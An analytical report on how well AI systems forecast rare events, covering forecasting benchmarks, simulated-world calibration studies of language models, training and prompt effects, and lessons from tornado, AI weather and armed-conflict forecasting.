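In the spring results, Metaculus found that the bots did worse than the professionals on the 63 yes-or-no questions, with a score of −2.51, and better on the 21 numerical ones, with a score of 3.47. These samples are small, but given the difference, the overall near-tie may not hold for yes-or-no questions.

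Results elsewhere also suggest that AI has caught up. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, and a year earlier thought they couldn't compete with the best people. These live contests are better evidence than the backtests behind some earlier claims of AI superiority. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, questions those claims because information about the outcomes can leak into backtests.

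The evidence for rough parity on ordinary questions is fairly strong, because the ForecastBench and FutureEval comparisons agree and only the ForecastBench one depends on old human forecasts.

### Why these scores reveal so little about rare events

A system could ignore every small risk in ForecastBench's market questions and keep almost the same score. Suppose half of those questions were about events with a true probability of 2%, and a forecaster as good as the superforecasters rounded its forecasts for those events down to 0. Its expected Brier score would rise by 0.0002, and its index would fall by about 0.04 points. If the true probabilities were 5%, the index would fall by about a quarter of a point. By comparison, Cassi's system and the superforecasters are one point apart, and both are more than four points above someone who copies the displayed price.

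It would be just as hard to spot a forecaster who was unusually good at these questions. If the market puts the chance of a war at 2% and one AI system correctly puts it at 4%, the system's advantage is 0.0004 per question. An 80% chance of detecting that advantage would require about 3,000 independent questions, compared with the 57 behind the superforecasters' market score. This estimate uses the same kind of calculation that gives roughly 350 forecasts for an advantage of 0.02.

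FutureEval uses logarithmic scores, but its samples are also small. If 20 of the 99 shared questions in a season each had a 2% chance of resolving to yes, there would be a 67% chance that none of them did. A team that forecast 0.1% on all 20 would then score about 0.4 points per question higher than a team that correctly forecast 2%, which is more than the gap between bots and professionals in the summer of 2026.

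A good score against the market price also means less if the price is wrong. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four platforms. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they had systematic biases in some highly consequential areas. An AI system that stays close to the crowd will share those biases, and ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment won't reveal them because it treats the price as the standard.

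In the ForecastBench data, Dominus found that the average entry did worst against the market on questions priced near 0 or 1, by about 0.035 more than on questions priced near 50%. Rounding to zero can't explain a loss of that size, because a forecaster who says 0 when the price is an accurate 5% loses only 0.0025 to the market on average. More likely, many entries gave a substantial probability to things that traders thought almost impossible, or doubted things that traders thought almost certain. Some may have had older information than traders did.

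## Do AI models give rare events too little probability or too much?

In simulated worlds, where researchers can measure how likely an event really was, AI models give rare events too much probability. But they tend to underestimate how much fast-growing quantities will grow. Developers adjust prompts, outputs and training in ways that can push low forecasts lower, so a forecasting system may err differently from its underlying model.

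### Replaying a city 1,000 times

With real events, luck can make it hard to tell whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by using the SimCity cities described earlier, which they let run without a mayor and with random disasters switched on. They paused each of the 15 cities at two dates and asked 25 yes-or-no questions over each of four periods (the next three, five, seven and ten years of game time), for 3,000 questions in all. Some questions were about whether a nuclear plant would melt down, a train would crash or a monster would appear at least twice.

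Each paused city is replayed 1,000 times, so a measured probability of 1.5% has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A forecast of 10% is therefore much too high, whether or not the event happens in any particular run.

The researchers then sorted the questions by these measured probabilities. In 826 questions the event never happened, and in 251 it happened in at least 95% of replays. Lee and colleagues call the 983 questions between 5% and 95% mid-range. The remaining 940, where the event happened in some replays but fewer than 5%, were the tail questions.

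Sorting by probability matters because sorting by outcome would decide the winner in advance. If the researchers had run each city once and kept only the disasters that occurred, whoever gave the highest probabilities would have won, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The lowest forecasts would have won if they had kept only the disasters that didn't occur.

### Every model was too high

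All 24 models overestimated the probability of the tail events. The average true probability was 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The table shows how many bits some of them lost compared with a forecaster who knew the true probabilities.

| Forecaster | Average loss on tail questions (bits) |
|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0.035 |
| Always 0 (scored as 0.1%) | 0.04 to 0.06 |
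| GPT-5.5, the best model | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.066 |
| Claude Fable | 0.084 |
| Base rate | 0.124 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, the worst model | 0.599 |

No model beat a constant forecast of 5%. That comparison is unfair, because only someone who knew how the researchers chose the tail set would know that every probability in it was 5% or less. Sixteen of the 24 models beat a fairer standard, the base rate, which is the average probability of the same question over the same number of years in the other 14 cities.

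The "always 0" row is calculated from the published averages. The scoring treats any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. Because the true probabilities average 1.5% and never exceed 5%, the loss from always forecasting 0 must be between about 0.04 and 0.06 bits. At least 22 of the 24 models did worse. Under the Brier score, all 24 would have done worse, because their forecasts were too high by at least 3.5 percentage points on average. A status-quo forecast would therefore outrank nearly every model on these questions under either rule, even though both rules are proper, because the models' errors were larger than the error from always forecasting 0.

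More capable models tended to overestimate rare events less. Lee and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, and found a rank correlation of −0.68 between a model's index score and its average forecast on tail questions. The capability and tail rankings differ near the top, where Claude Fable had the highest capability score but came sixth on tail questions. ForecastBench scores were less closely related to tail performance. Among the 17 models that had one, the rank correlation with the tail score was 0.45, with a confidence interval that included zero.

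### How much of the overestimate is real?

Some of the apparent overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose 100 questions look identical to a forecaster, but the true probability is 1% for 80 of them and 31% for the other 20. The best possible forecast is 7% for every question, which is right on average. If the researchers then keep only the 80 questions at 1%, that forecast looks seven times too high.

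Lee and colleagues discuss this kind of selection effect. It could be large here because the models saw only a written report on each city's population, pollution, crime and past disasters, while the replays started from the complete state of the game. Even a model that made perfect use of the report would have overestimated some tail events.

Selection can't be the only cause, though, because the overestimate changes with how the researchers ask the questions. In the main experiment, each prompt contained 50 questions. Lee and colleagues also gave eight of the models the same questions about five cities in prompts of different sizes.

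| Questions per prompt | Average overestimate on tail questions | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points | 0.241 |
| 4 | 10 points | 0.137 |
| 50 | 7 points | 0.100 |

The events and their probabilities were the same in every row, so at least half of the 15-point overestimate came from how the researchers asked the questions. The main results may therefore understate the error a user would get by asking about one disaster at a time.

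Part of the reason is the prompt, which used 0.65 and 0.03 as example probabilities to show the models how to format an answer. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to about a quarter of the questions it received singly. Leaving out every answer of 0.65 lowers the average loss for single questions from 0.241 to 0.208 bits, which is still about twice the loss when it received 50 questions together. The prompt also told models to avoid answering exactly 0 or 1 unless they were absolutely sure, which may have discouraged very low forecasts.

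Ignorance of the game doesn't seem to be the main cause. The researchers tested the models on 206 true-or-false statements about how the simulation works. Among models of similar capability, those that scored higher made better mid-range forecasts, but their tail forecasts were hardly better. Claude Fable scored highest, although the researchers had used it to draft the statements.

Lee and colleagues also set each model's reasoning to the lowest available level where they could control it. They tried the next level up with seven models in a different simulation, and five improved slightly, but that check covered only mid-range questions. More reasoning might reduce the overestimate of rare events, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

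### A game that rewards low forecasts

The other simulation was FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game modelled on Civilization, in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete for territory. Lee and colleagues paused eight games at turn 60 and played each one forward from that point 1,000 times, up to turn 210. They asked 300 tail questions, such as whether a civilisation would split in a civil war, and 750 mid-range questions with probabilities spread evenly between 5% and 95%.

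| Questions | True probability | Average model forecast | Average base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 2% | 21% | 17% |
| Mid-range | 50% | 31% | 48% |

The models again overestimated the probability of the rare events, but the base rate was too high by almost as much. A civil war might be unlikely in one game and likely in the other seven, so a forecaster who relies on those seven will overestimate its probability in the one where it is rare. Most of the overestimate in this game could therefore be a selection effect.

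The mid-range error is harder to explain away, because the base rate was nearly right there while the models' probabilities were 19 points too low. The models had no bias on questions that compared two civilisations, such as which would have more territory, but their probabilities were 21 to 26 points too low on questions about whether something would happen or a number would reach a threshold. "Yes" usually means change in those questions, so this is the best evidence in the study that models lean towards the status quo.

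However, the models barely distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. They gave an average of 26% to events with a true probability of about 9%, and 38% to events with a true probability of about 91%. Forecasts this similar will be too high for rare events and too low for common ones, regardless of any general bias for or against change.

The nine models that beat the base rate on tail questions were the ones that gave the lowest forecasts overall. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of 24 on tail questions but 22nd on mid-range questions, and GPT-5 Nano ranked second on tail questions but 23rd on mid-range questions. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on mid-range questions, ranked 18th on tail questions. Across all the models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.70.

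On 50 further questions about almost certain events, whose probability averaged 98%, GPT-5 Nano did about as badly as a constant forecast of 17%. No model beat a constant forecast of 50% on these questions.

A ranking based only on FreeCiv's tail questions would thus favour the models closest to a status-quo forecast. A forecaster who always answered 0 would have beaten every model, with a loss of roughly 0.06 to 0.08 bits, compared with 0.151 for Sonnet 5. In the city simulation, by contrast, models that did well on tail questions generally did well on mid-range questions too. A good tail score is much better evidence of skill when the same model also gives high probabilities to likely events.

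### Too little growth

Lee and colleagues also asked for numbers, such as how many cities a civilisation would capture, and the models answered with percentiles. If a model's 75th percentile is ten cities, it gives a 25% chance to more than ten, so across many questions the outcome should exceed the 75th percentile no more than 25% of the time.

In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 55.8% of the time. Forecasts only 30 turns ahead had the same problem, with a figure of 58.9%. It appeared in eight of the nine types of question. The exception was the number of "wonders", the game's great building projects, where outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile only 8.2% of the time.

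The models expected growth, but too little of it. Most quantities in FreeCiv rise steeply after turn 60, and a forecaster who added the typical change from the other games to the current value would have had less than a fifth of the best model's loss. Persistence forecasts, which assume that every quantity stays at its current value or that nothing further is captured or built, did worse than every model.

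Historical measles data show an even larger error. The researchers gave 28 models weekly case counts from US states between 1928 and 1962 and asked them to forecast later counts. Twenty weeks ahead, the outcome exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time. Most prompts didn't label the numbers, but labeling them as measles cases didn't help. On a smaller matched set, the rate was 85.5% without the label and 91.8% with it.

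The measles figure probably exaggerates the bias. Lee and colleagues selected seasons with sufficiently large outbreaks and used data from the complete season to start each forecast before the peak. A health official in 1935 wouldn't have known that cases were about to climb, so even an official who was perfectly calibrated across all seasons would seem to forecast too low if we counted only the seasons with large outbreaks. The game figure is better evidence because the researchers drew those questions at random from 1,462 of the 1,502 they had generated.

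The models' limited information may explain some of these errors, but a third simulation, of an epidemic among 5,000 people, suggests that it can't explain them all. The report gave the infection rate, the number of people infected and the average length of an infection. Putting those figures into a textbook equation produced better forecasts than 17 of the 24 models made.

A model can overestimate the chance of a meltdown and also underestimate growth. If the true chance of a meltdown is 1.5%, a forecast can be too low by at most 1.5 percentage points but too high by as much as 98.5, so random errors raise the average forecast. Growth forecasts have no such limit nearby, and a model that extends a slow start in a straight line will be too low when growth accelerates. A model could overestimate the chance that a new outbreak starts and then badly underestimate its size, and the second error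 may be worse for someone preparing for an epidemic.

### What prompts and news do to a forecast

Metaculus's standard prompt advises models to put extra weight on the status quo, which helps only a model that overestimates the chance of change. In FreeCiv, the models overestimated the chance of rare changes and underestimated the chance of more likely ones, so the advice could improve a model's forecasts of rare changes but worsen its forecasts of the others.

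Metaculus's survey of bot makers compares bots that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of one sentence of advice. To measure that effect, someone would have to run the same model on the same questions with and without the advice, and report rare events separately. The prompt-size experiment suggests the effect could be large, since just putting more questions in a prompt halved the average overestimate.

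News can lead models to give rare events too much probability, because journalists write about things that might change. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four older models on 150 prediction-market questions from 2025, with and without news excerpts. One question asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, one model correctly answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines describing such a rise as likely, it switched to yes with 65% confidence.

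News lowered accuracy on geopolitical questions for three of the four models. The largest fall, from 88% to 76%, was a difference of only three answers out of 25. News didn't always make models predict more change. Karkar and Chopra asked whether applications to an academic programme called MATS would open in March. The model correctly predicted that they would, but switched to no when given news about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

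FreeCiv allows a cleaner test of how models respond to new information, because the researchers can calculate how much a fact should change a forecast. Lee and colleagues told the models one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked the same question again. The average forecast moved by 17 points, although the fact changed the true probability by only about seven. When the researchers repeated a question without new information, forecasts moved by less than three points. The models usually moved in the right direction when the fact really mattered, and they did not consistently overreact or underreact.

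### Pushing forecasts towards 0 and 1

Some developers believe their models' forecasts are too cautious, so they adjust them before submission. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater that makes this kind of adjustment. They found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, often 60% for an event that should get 85%. They suspect that training on human ratings causes this.

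Their system averages ten forecasts and has another model revise the average after further searches. It then makes the result more extreme by converting the probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplying by √3 (about 1.73), and converting back. A forecast of 50% doesn't change, and any other moves towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.

| Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|
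| 40% | 33% |
| 20% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.035% |

On a set of ForecastBench questions, this adjustment improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%.

Whether the adjustment helps with rare events depends on the original forecast. If a model gives 10% to a war with a 2% chance, the adjustment brings the forecast very close to 2%. If the model had correctly given 2%, the adjusted forecast would be 0.12%, too low by a factor of about 17. This would worsen the Brier score by only about 0.00035 per question, or one-eighteenth of the average gain that Alur and colleagues report. The logarithmic score, as shown earlier, penalises this kind of mistake far more heavily.

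Choosing the multiplier by Brier score can produce status-quo forecasts unintentionally. The developer in effect fits the multiplier to middling forecasts, where the score can improve most, and then applies it to small risks as well. Alur and colleagues took their multiplier from earlier research to avoid tailoring it to the benchmark. A multiplier of 2.27 would have given their system the best score, but it would also have turned a 2% forecast into 0.015%.

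The models in the city simulation gave tail events an average probability of 5% to 30%, so this adjustment would probably have helped many of them. But unlike the Bridgewater system, they had no search tools and made one forecast per question. Not every model hedges towards 50%, either. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) found that events DeepSeek R1 gave a 60–70% chance happened only about half the time. The adjustment would have made those forecasts worse by raising them to around 75%.

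### Training on rewards

Developers can also train a model to forecast by rewarding it for good scores. Even if accurate probabilities earn the highest average reward, the trained model may still give inaccurate ones, because a common training method changes the size of the rewards.

The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is like the training that Turtel and colleagues used in that it reinforces whichever of a model's several forecasts for a question score above their average. Suppose an event has a 2% chance and the forecasts are all close to 2%. With a Brier reward, training pushes the forecasts up 49 times as hard when the event happens as it pushes them down when it doesn't. Since the event fails to happen 49 times as often as it happens, the pushes cancel out on average and the forecasts stay near 2%.

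However, standard GRPO also divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Every group then has about the same influence, whether its scores differed a little or a lot. The upward pushes are no longer 49 times as strong as the downward ones, but the downward ones are still 49 times as frequent, so the forecasts drift towards 0. The same arithmetic pushes forecasts towards 0 for any event with a chance below 50% and towards 1 for any event with a chance above 50%, so the training rewards status-quo forecasts even though the scoring rule is proper.

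Levy used this method in an Oxford thesis and later acknowledged the problem, citing Bereket and Leskovec's *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), which found that removing the division improves calibration.

In Levy's own experiments, training on outcomes had a quite different result. Small models with up to 14 billion parameters could look up old versions of Wikipedia pages and received rewards based on how real questions had resolved. They ended up answering 50% to everything, which Levy attributes to the randomness of the outcomes. For a rare event such as a war, 50% is far higher than a status-quo forecast.

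Levy tested the effect of randomness with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded some models for getting close to the correct answer. For others, Levy treated the answer as a percentage probability, flipped a coin weighted to match, and rewarded the model for getting close to 100 or 0, depending on the result. The models rewarded on the correct answer got about 75% of the problems right. Those rewarded on coin flips averaged about 65%, slightly worse than a model rewarded only for using the right format. No probability in this experiment was below 25%, and a 2% risk should be harder still to learn from single outcomes, since the event doesn't happen in 49 out of 50 examples.

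Training on market prices worked better. Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the current prices of 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions instead of their outcomes, and it came closer to those prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this teaches a model to imitate traders, including any mistakes they make about rare events, and Levy gives no separate results for low probabilities. The experiment by Turtel and colleagues, with a much larger model, has a similar gap.

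Lee and colleagues suggest training models on simulated worlds, with rewards based on the share of replays in which an event happened. A model that gave a 2% risk a probability of 2% would then get the best possible reward every time. If it were scored on single outcomes instead, a forecast of 0% would score better in 49 cases out of 50. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained this way would forecast real wars or epidemics better.

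## What do weather and conflict forecasting show about scoring rare events?

Weather forecasters ran into the problem of status-quo forecasts as early as 1884, when J. P. Finley published the results of experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States and reported that more than 95% had been correct. Within six months, three papers had criticised how he measured success (Murphy, *The Finley Affair*, 1996).

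CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the full results.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, but would have missed all 51 tornadoes. Finley correctly forecast 28 of them, though 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms.

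### Scores that leave out the easy noes

Finley's accuracy is so high because it includes 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, most of which were probably easy. The threat score leaves these out and divides hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses, so Finley gets 28/123, or 0.23. Someone who never forecasts a tornado gets 0, but someone who always forecasts one gets 51/2,803, or 0.02, even though this takes no knowledge.

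The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, one of Finley's critics, proposed a score that removes this credit. The Peirce skill score is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster warned about, minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which the forecaster gave a warning. Finley gets 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. Never warning scores 0 (0 − 0), and so does always warning (1 − 1). Warning at random also scores 0 on average, because random warnings are equally common with and without a tornado.

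A forecaster can still inflate both scores by warning too often. Under the Peirce score, catching one more tornado adds 1/51, while one more false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, about 1/54 as much. Warning therefore raises the expected score whenever the risk is above the base rate of 1.8%. Suppose Finley had issued 300 more warnings, each on an occasion with a 3% chance of a tornado. He could have expected nine more hits and 291 more false alarms. His Peirce score would have risen to 0.59, although 91% of all his warnings would have been false.

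His threat score would have fallen to 0.09, but the threat score also rewards some warnings about tornadoes that probably won't happen. An extra warning with probability *p* of being right adds *p* to the expected number of hits and 1 − *p* to the expected number of false alarms. This raises a threat score of *s* if *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *s*. With Finley's score of 0.23, warning about any risk above roughly 19% would raise the score.

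Finley's forecasts were yes or no, so he had to choose how likely a tornado must be before he warned of one. The threshold that gives the best score is 50% for accuracy, about 19% for the threat score and 2% for the Peirce score. None of these thresholds depends on how much harm a tornado or a false alarm does. A forecaster who gives probabilities can report a 3% chance of a tornado and let the people at risk decide whether to act.

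### Why the scores fade as events get rarer

These scores also tend to shrink for rarer events, even if the forecaster is just as good. Suppose someone forecasts the strongest wind each day, forecasts and outcomes both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The forecaster warns of a storm whenever the forecast is above the storm threshold. The table shows what happens as we raise that threshold.

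| Storm frequency | Accuracy | Accuracy of never warning | Threat score | Peirce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 10 | 91.2% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 1 in 100 | 98.8% | 99% | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.85% | 99.9% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.984% | 99.99% | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The correlation is 0.8 in every row, but the threat score falls by about three quarters from top to bottom. For still rarer storms, both the threat and Peirce scores would approach 0, while accuracy would approach 100% for almost any forecaster. A threat score of 0.10 for once-in-a-generation storms can reflect the same skill as 0.39 for ordinary ones, so it only makes sense to compare forecasters on events of similar rarity.

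### AI weather models on record-breaking days

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather and now beat physics-based models on many average scores. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested whether AI models also do better when the weather breaks records. They compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, a forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces by solving physical equations.

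A record was a temperature or wind speed beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for the same place and calendar month. The AI models were trained on roughly the same years. The researchers found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land in 2020. They counted each point on a map grid separately, so a single heatwave can account for thousands of records.

Over the whole year, all three AI models forecast wind better than HRES, and all but Pangu-Weather forecast temperature better at most lead times. For record-breaking events alone, HRES forecast heat, cold and wind better at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and they underestimated temperature records more the further those records went past the old ones.

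Part of the explanation is that developers train these models to give one number for each place and time, and to minimise the squared error of that number. Suppose the record high is 40°C, and tomorrow's high has an 80% chance of being 34°C and a 20% chance of being 42°C. Forecasting the average, 35.6°C, gives the lowest expected squared error, about 10, compared with 13 for 34°C and 51 for 42°C. A model trained this way will therefore forecast a high well below the record, even if it has correctly learned that there is a one-in-five chance of breaking it.

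Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this makes the comparison unfair. HRES is a single simulation of what might happen, so it can show 42°C, while a model trained to give an average can't.

They are right that the two kinds of forecast have different aims, but averaging alone doesn't explain why HRES did better. If HRES were a random pick from the two possibilities in the example, it would show 34°C on 80% of the days that reached 42°C. Its average squared error on those days would be 51, compared with 41 for always forecasting 35.6°C. So HRES must have had extra information about the record days or a tendency to run warm on them. This fits Wessel and colleagues' own data, in which HRES was warmer than the average of the European centre's other simulations for over 80% of heat records. A random simulation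 would be warmer about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues also shifted the forecasts up and down by varying amounts, which should offset some of the smoothing. HRES still had fewer false alarms than GraphCast at any given share of records caught. But they scored the two models against different reference data, which could affect the result.

### Removing the worst storms from the training data

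AI models may also struggle with events stronger than any they were trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on different selections of weather data from 1979 to 2015, one of which left out every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. They then tested all the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

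Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, and a Category 5 storm in these data has a pressure below about 970 hectopascals. The version trained on all the data forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though it made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hectopascals. When it started from a storm that was already strong, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Removing a quarter of the data at random, while keeping the strong storms, did not cause these problems.

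All the versions were about equally accurate at forecasting global weather and the storms' paths. An average score would therefore not have shown that one of them couldn't forecast the most destructive storms.

The models did better when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean. For three of 13 storms in the western Pacific, a version that had never seen a strong storm there did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, probably because they form differently. So FourCastNet could learn about strong storms in a region where it had seen none from similar storms elsewhere, but not from storms that only had similarly low pressure. FourCastNet is an older model, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the newest models in these studies.

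### Newer models that forecast a range

Newer AI weather models produce an ensemble of dozens of possible forecasts instead of one average. If 10 of 50 forecasts show a record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Wessel and colleagues tested two of Google DeepMind's models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They compared both models with the European centre's physics ensemble, raw and statistically corrected using its past errors.

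| | Physics, raw | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier skill on heat records, three days ahead | 0 (reference) | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every simulation | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The AI models had the best Brier scores and forecast roughly the right number of records. Zhang and colleagues had expected such models to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather because they learn from the same historical data. For heat, at least, that trouble did not make them worse than the physics ensemble.

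The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as the AI models did, but it forecast about 39% more records than occurred. Counting only missed records would rate it as highly as the AI models. The AI models have better Brier scores because the Brier score also penalises false alarms.

The ranking depends partly on which temperature data the forecasts are scored against. Weather centres combine observations with a physical model to estimate conditions everywhere on the map, and two widely used sets of estimates contain different records. One had 622,799 heat records in 2022 and the other had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against the older set, the physics ensemble had better Brier scores than the AI models for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues then checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI models again scored better. WeatherNext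 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half. The choice of reference data mattered much less for average scores.

The improvement is less complete for tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models, under their research names GenCast and FGN, on storms from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual path a higher probability than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did for 78%. Both models still underestimated peak winds, especially in the first several days, while the physics ensemble was within 10% of the reference on average.

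The researchers selected the 41 storms from a list of 53, keeping only those that enough simulations in each ensemble had reproduced. They didn't test the models on periods when no storm formed. Their results are good evidence that AI can forecast where an existing storm will go, but they don't show how often it raises false alarms.

### When "no change" beat the conflict models

Conflict researchers have a harder version of Finley's problem, with fewer events and no physical equations. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. In its first competition, entrants predicted how the number of deaths would change. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that a basic model that always predicted no change beat most entrants.

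This result reflects less badly on the entrants than it may seem, because they had to give a single number. VIEWS forecasts monthly deaths for each country and for map squares about 55 km across. No deaths occur in 87% of country-months or in about 99% of square-months. For a peaceful country with a small risk of war, the best single guess is usually close to zero, so even a good model's forecast will look much like the no-change model's.

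A single-number forecast can also be the same for very different risks. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths. An aid agency would want to prepare for the first and might ignore the second. (Hegre and colleagues use a similar example with a 60% chance of one death, but that averages only 0.6.)

For the next competition, the organisers therefore asked for a full probability distribution, expressed as about 1,000 possible death counts for each place and month. Their main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for whether there will be more than zero deaths, more than one, more than two, and so on. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

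This lets an entrant express a small risk of a large war but barely rewards them for it. Suppose there is a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. A forecaster who reports these probabilities has an expected CRPS of 1.188, while one who says there will certainly be no deaths has an expected CRPS of 1.2. The first score is only 1% better, the same relative difference as under the Brier score.

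The organisers also used a logarithmic score as a secondary measure. They grouped death counts into ranges, such as 26–50, and added a small probability to each range so that no forecast could get an infinite penalty. The table shows how four simple forecasts scored at the country level over 2018–2023. Lower is better in both columns.

| Forecast | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 1.59 |
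| Same as the latest available month | 158.2 | 1.14 |
| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 | 1.14 |
| The same country's past 12 months | 49.4 | 0.65 |

The random draws amount to a global base rate. They beat the forecast of no deaths by 1% on CRPS and by 28% on the logarithmic score, so their measured advantage depends heavily on the scoring rule. For map squares, where deaths are even rarer, the two forecasts had the same average CRPS to two decimal places.

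Persistence was by far the worst forecast on CRPS, mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679 and the forecast of no deaths scored 54. The likely cause is Ethiopia. The latest data available for the 2023 forecasts were from October 2022, and a peace agreement ended the war in Tigray that November, so persistence kept predicting wartime deaths after the war had ended. Hegre and colleagues blame new wars, but those can't be the main reason. A forecast of no deaths is penalised for every death that occurs, so persistence could do this much worse only by predicting deaths that didn't happen.

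CRPS also gives the most weight to the deadliest wars, because an error of 10,000 deaths counts 1,000 times as much as an error of ten. That makes sense if the goal is to reflect lives lost, but it leaves very little evidence for judging forecasts, because a few wars account for much of the score. Ethiopia and Ukraine accounted for nine of the ten largest penalties for the forecast of no deaths.

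### What full distributions changed

Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts, which included live forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported interim standings as of February 2025. A simple benchmark called Conflictology, which uses recent history as the forecast, ranked first for both countries and map squares, with several entrants close behind.

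Conflictology is better than predicting no change, because it gives a range for countries with recent violence. But if a country has had 12 months without deaths, all 12 values in its forecast are zero, so the benchmark assigns zero probability to a new war there. The organisers of one contest had redesigned it to reward warnings of unlikely escalation, but the early leader still made status-quo forecasts for every country that had been peaceful for the past year.

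The more complex models may still be better than the rankings suggest. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the leading entries for map squares, a model that combines many decision trees. In tests on 2018–2023, the model beat benchmarks based on conflict history on all three of the competition's measures, with few exceptions. The margins were small because fewer than 0.4% of the monthly values in the training data were above zero and nearly every forecast gets the zeros right. The paper's simulations suggest that such small margins can reflect large differences in quality.

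Their models' lead became clear when they looked only at countries and years with some violence. That is partly the forecaster's dilemma again, since they had left out the countries where nobody died. The same ranking method put their models at a disadvantage in countries without violence. Mittermaier and colleagues also note that current systems are much better at identifying where conflict is likely than when it will break out. Such a system can score well by giving high probabilities to countries already at war, even if it never warns of a new war.

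### Which methods work for one-off events

An AI benchmark could ask for probability distributions even without a long historical record. It could ask how many people will die in a war as well as whether one will start, which would test whether a forecaster distinguishes a border clash from a catastrophe. It could also ask how many people will use a new product or how high an AI model will score on a test. Organisers would still need to report a logarithmic score alongside CRPS.

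Benchmark designers could also resolve each rare-event question twice, using independent sources. If two sources agree on only half of the coups, as the weather estimates did on record-breaking events, a ranking based on either source is unreliable. Checking a political event would take more work than checking a temperature, but a benchmark has far fewer events to check.

Other methods need many past cases. Wessel and colleagues could check whether forecast heat records matched observed ones because they had hundreds of thousands of records, though many came from the same heatwaves. They also used two years of daily forecasts to correct the physics ensemble separately for each location. Nobody has hundreds of past forecasts of coups in one country. Researchers can pool countries, but then they must assume that a forecaster makes the same kind of mistake in all of them.

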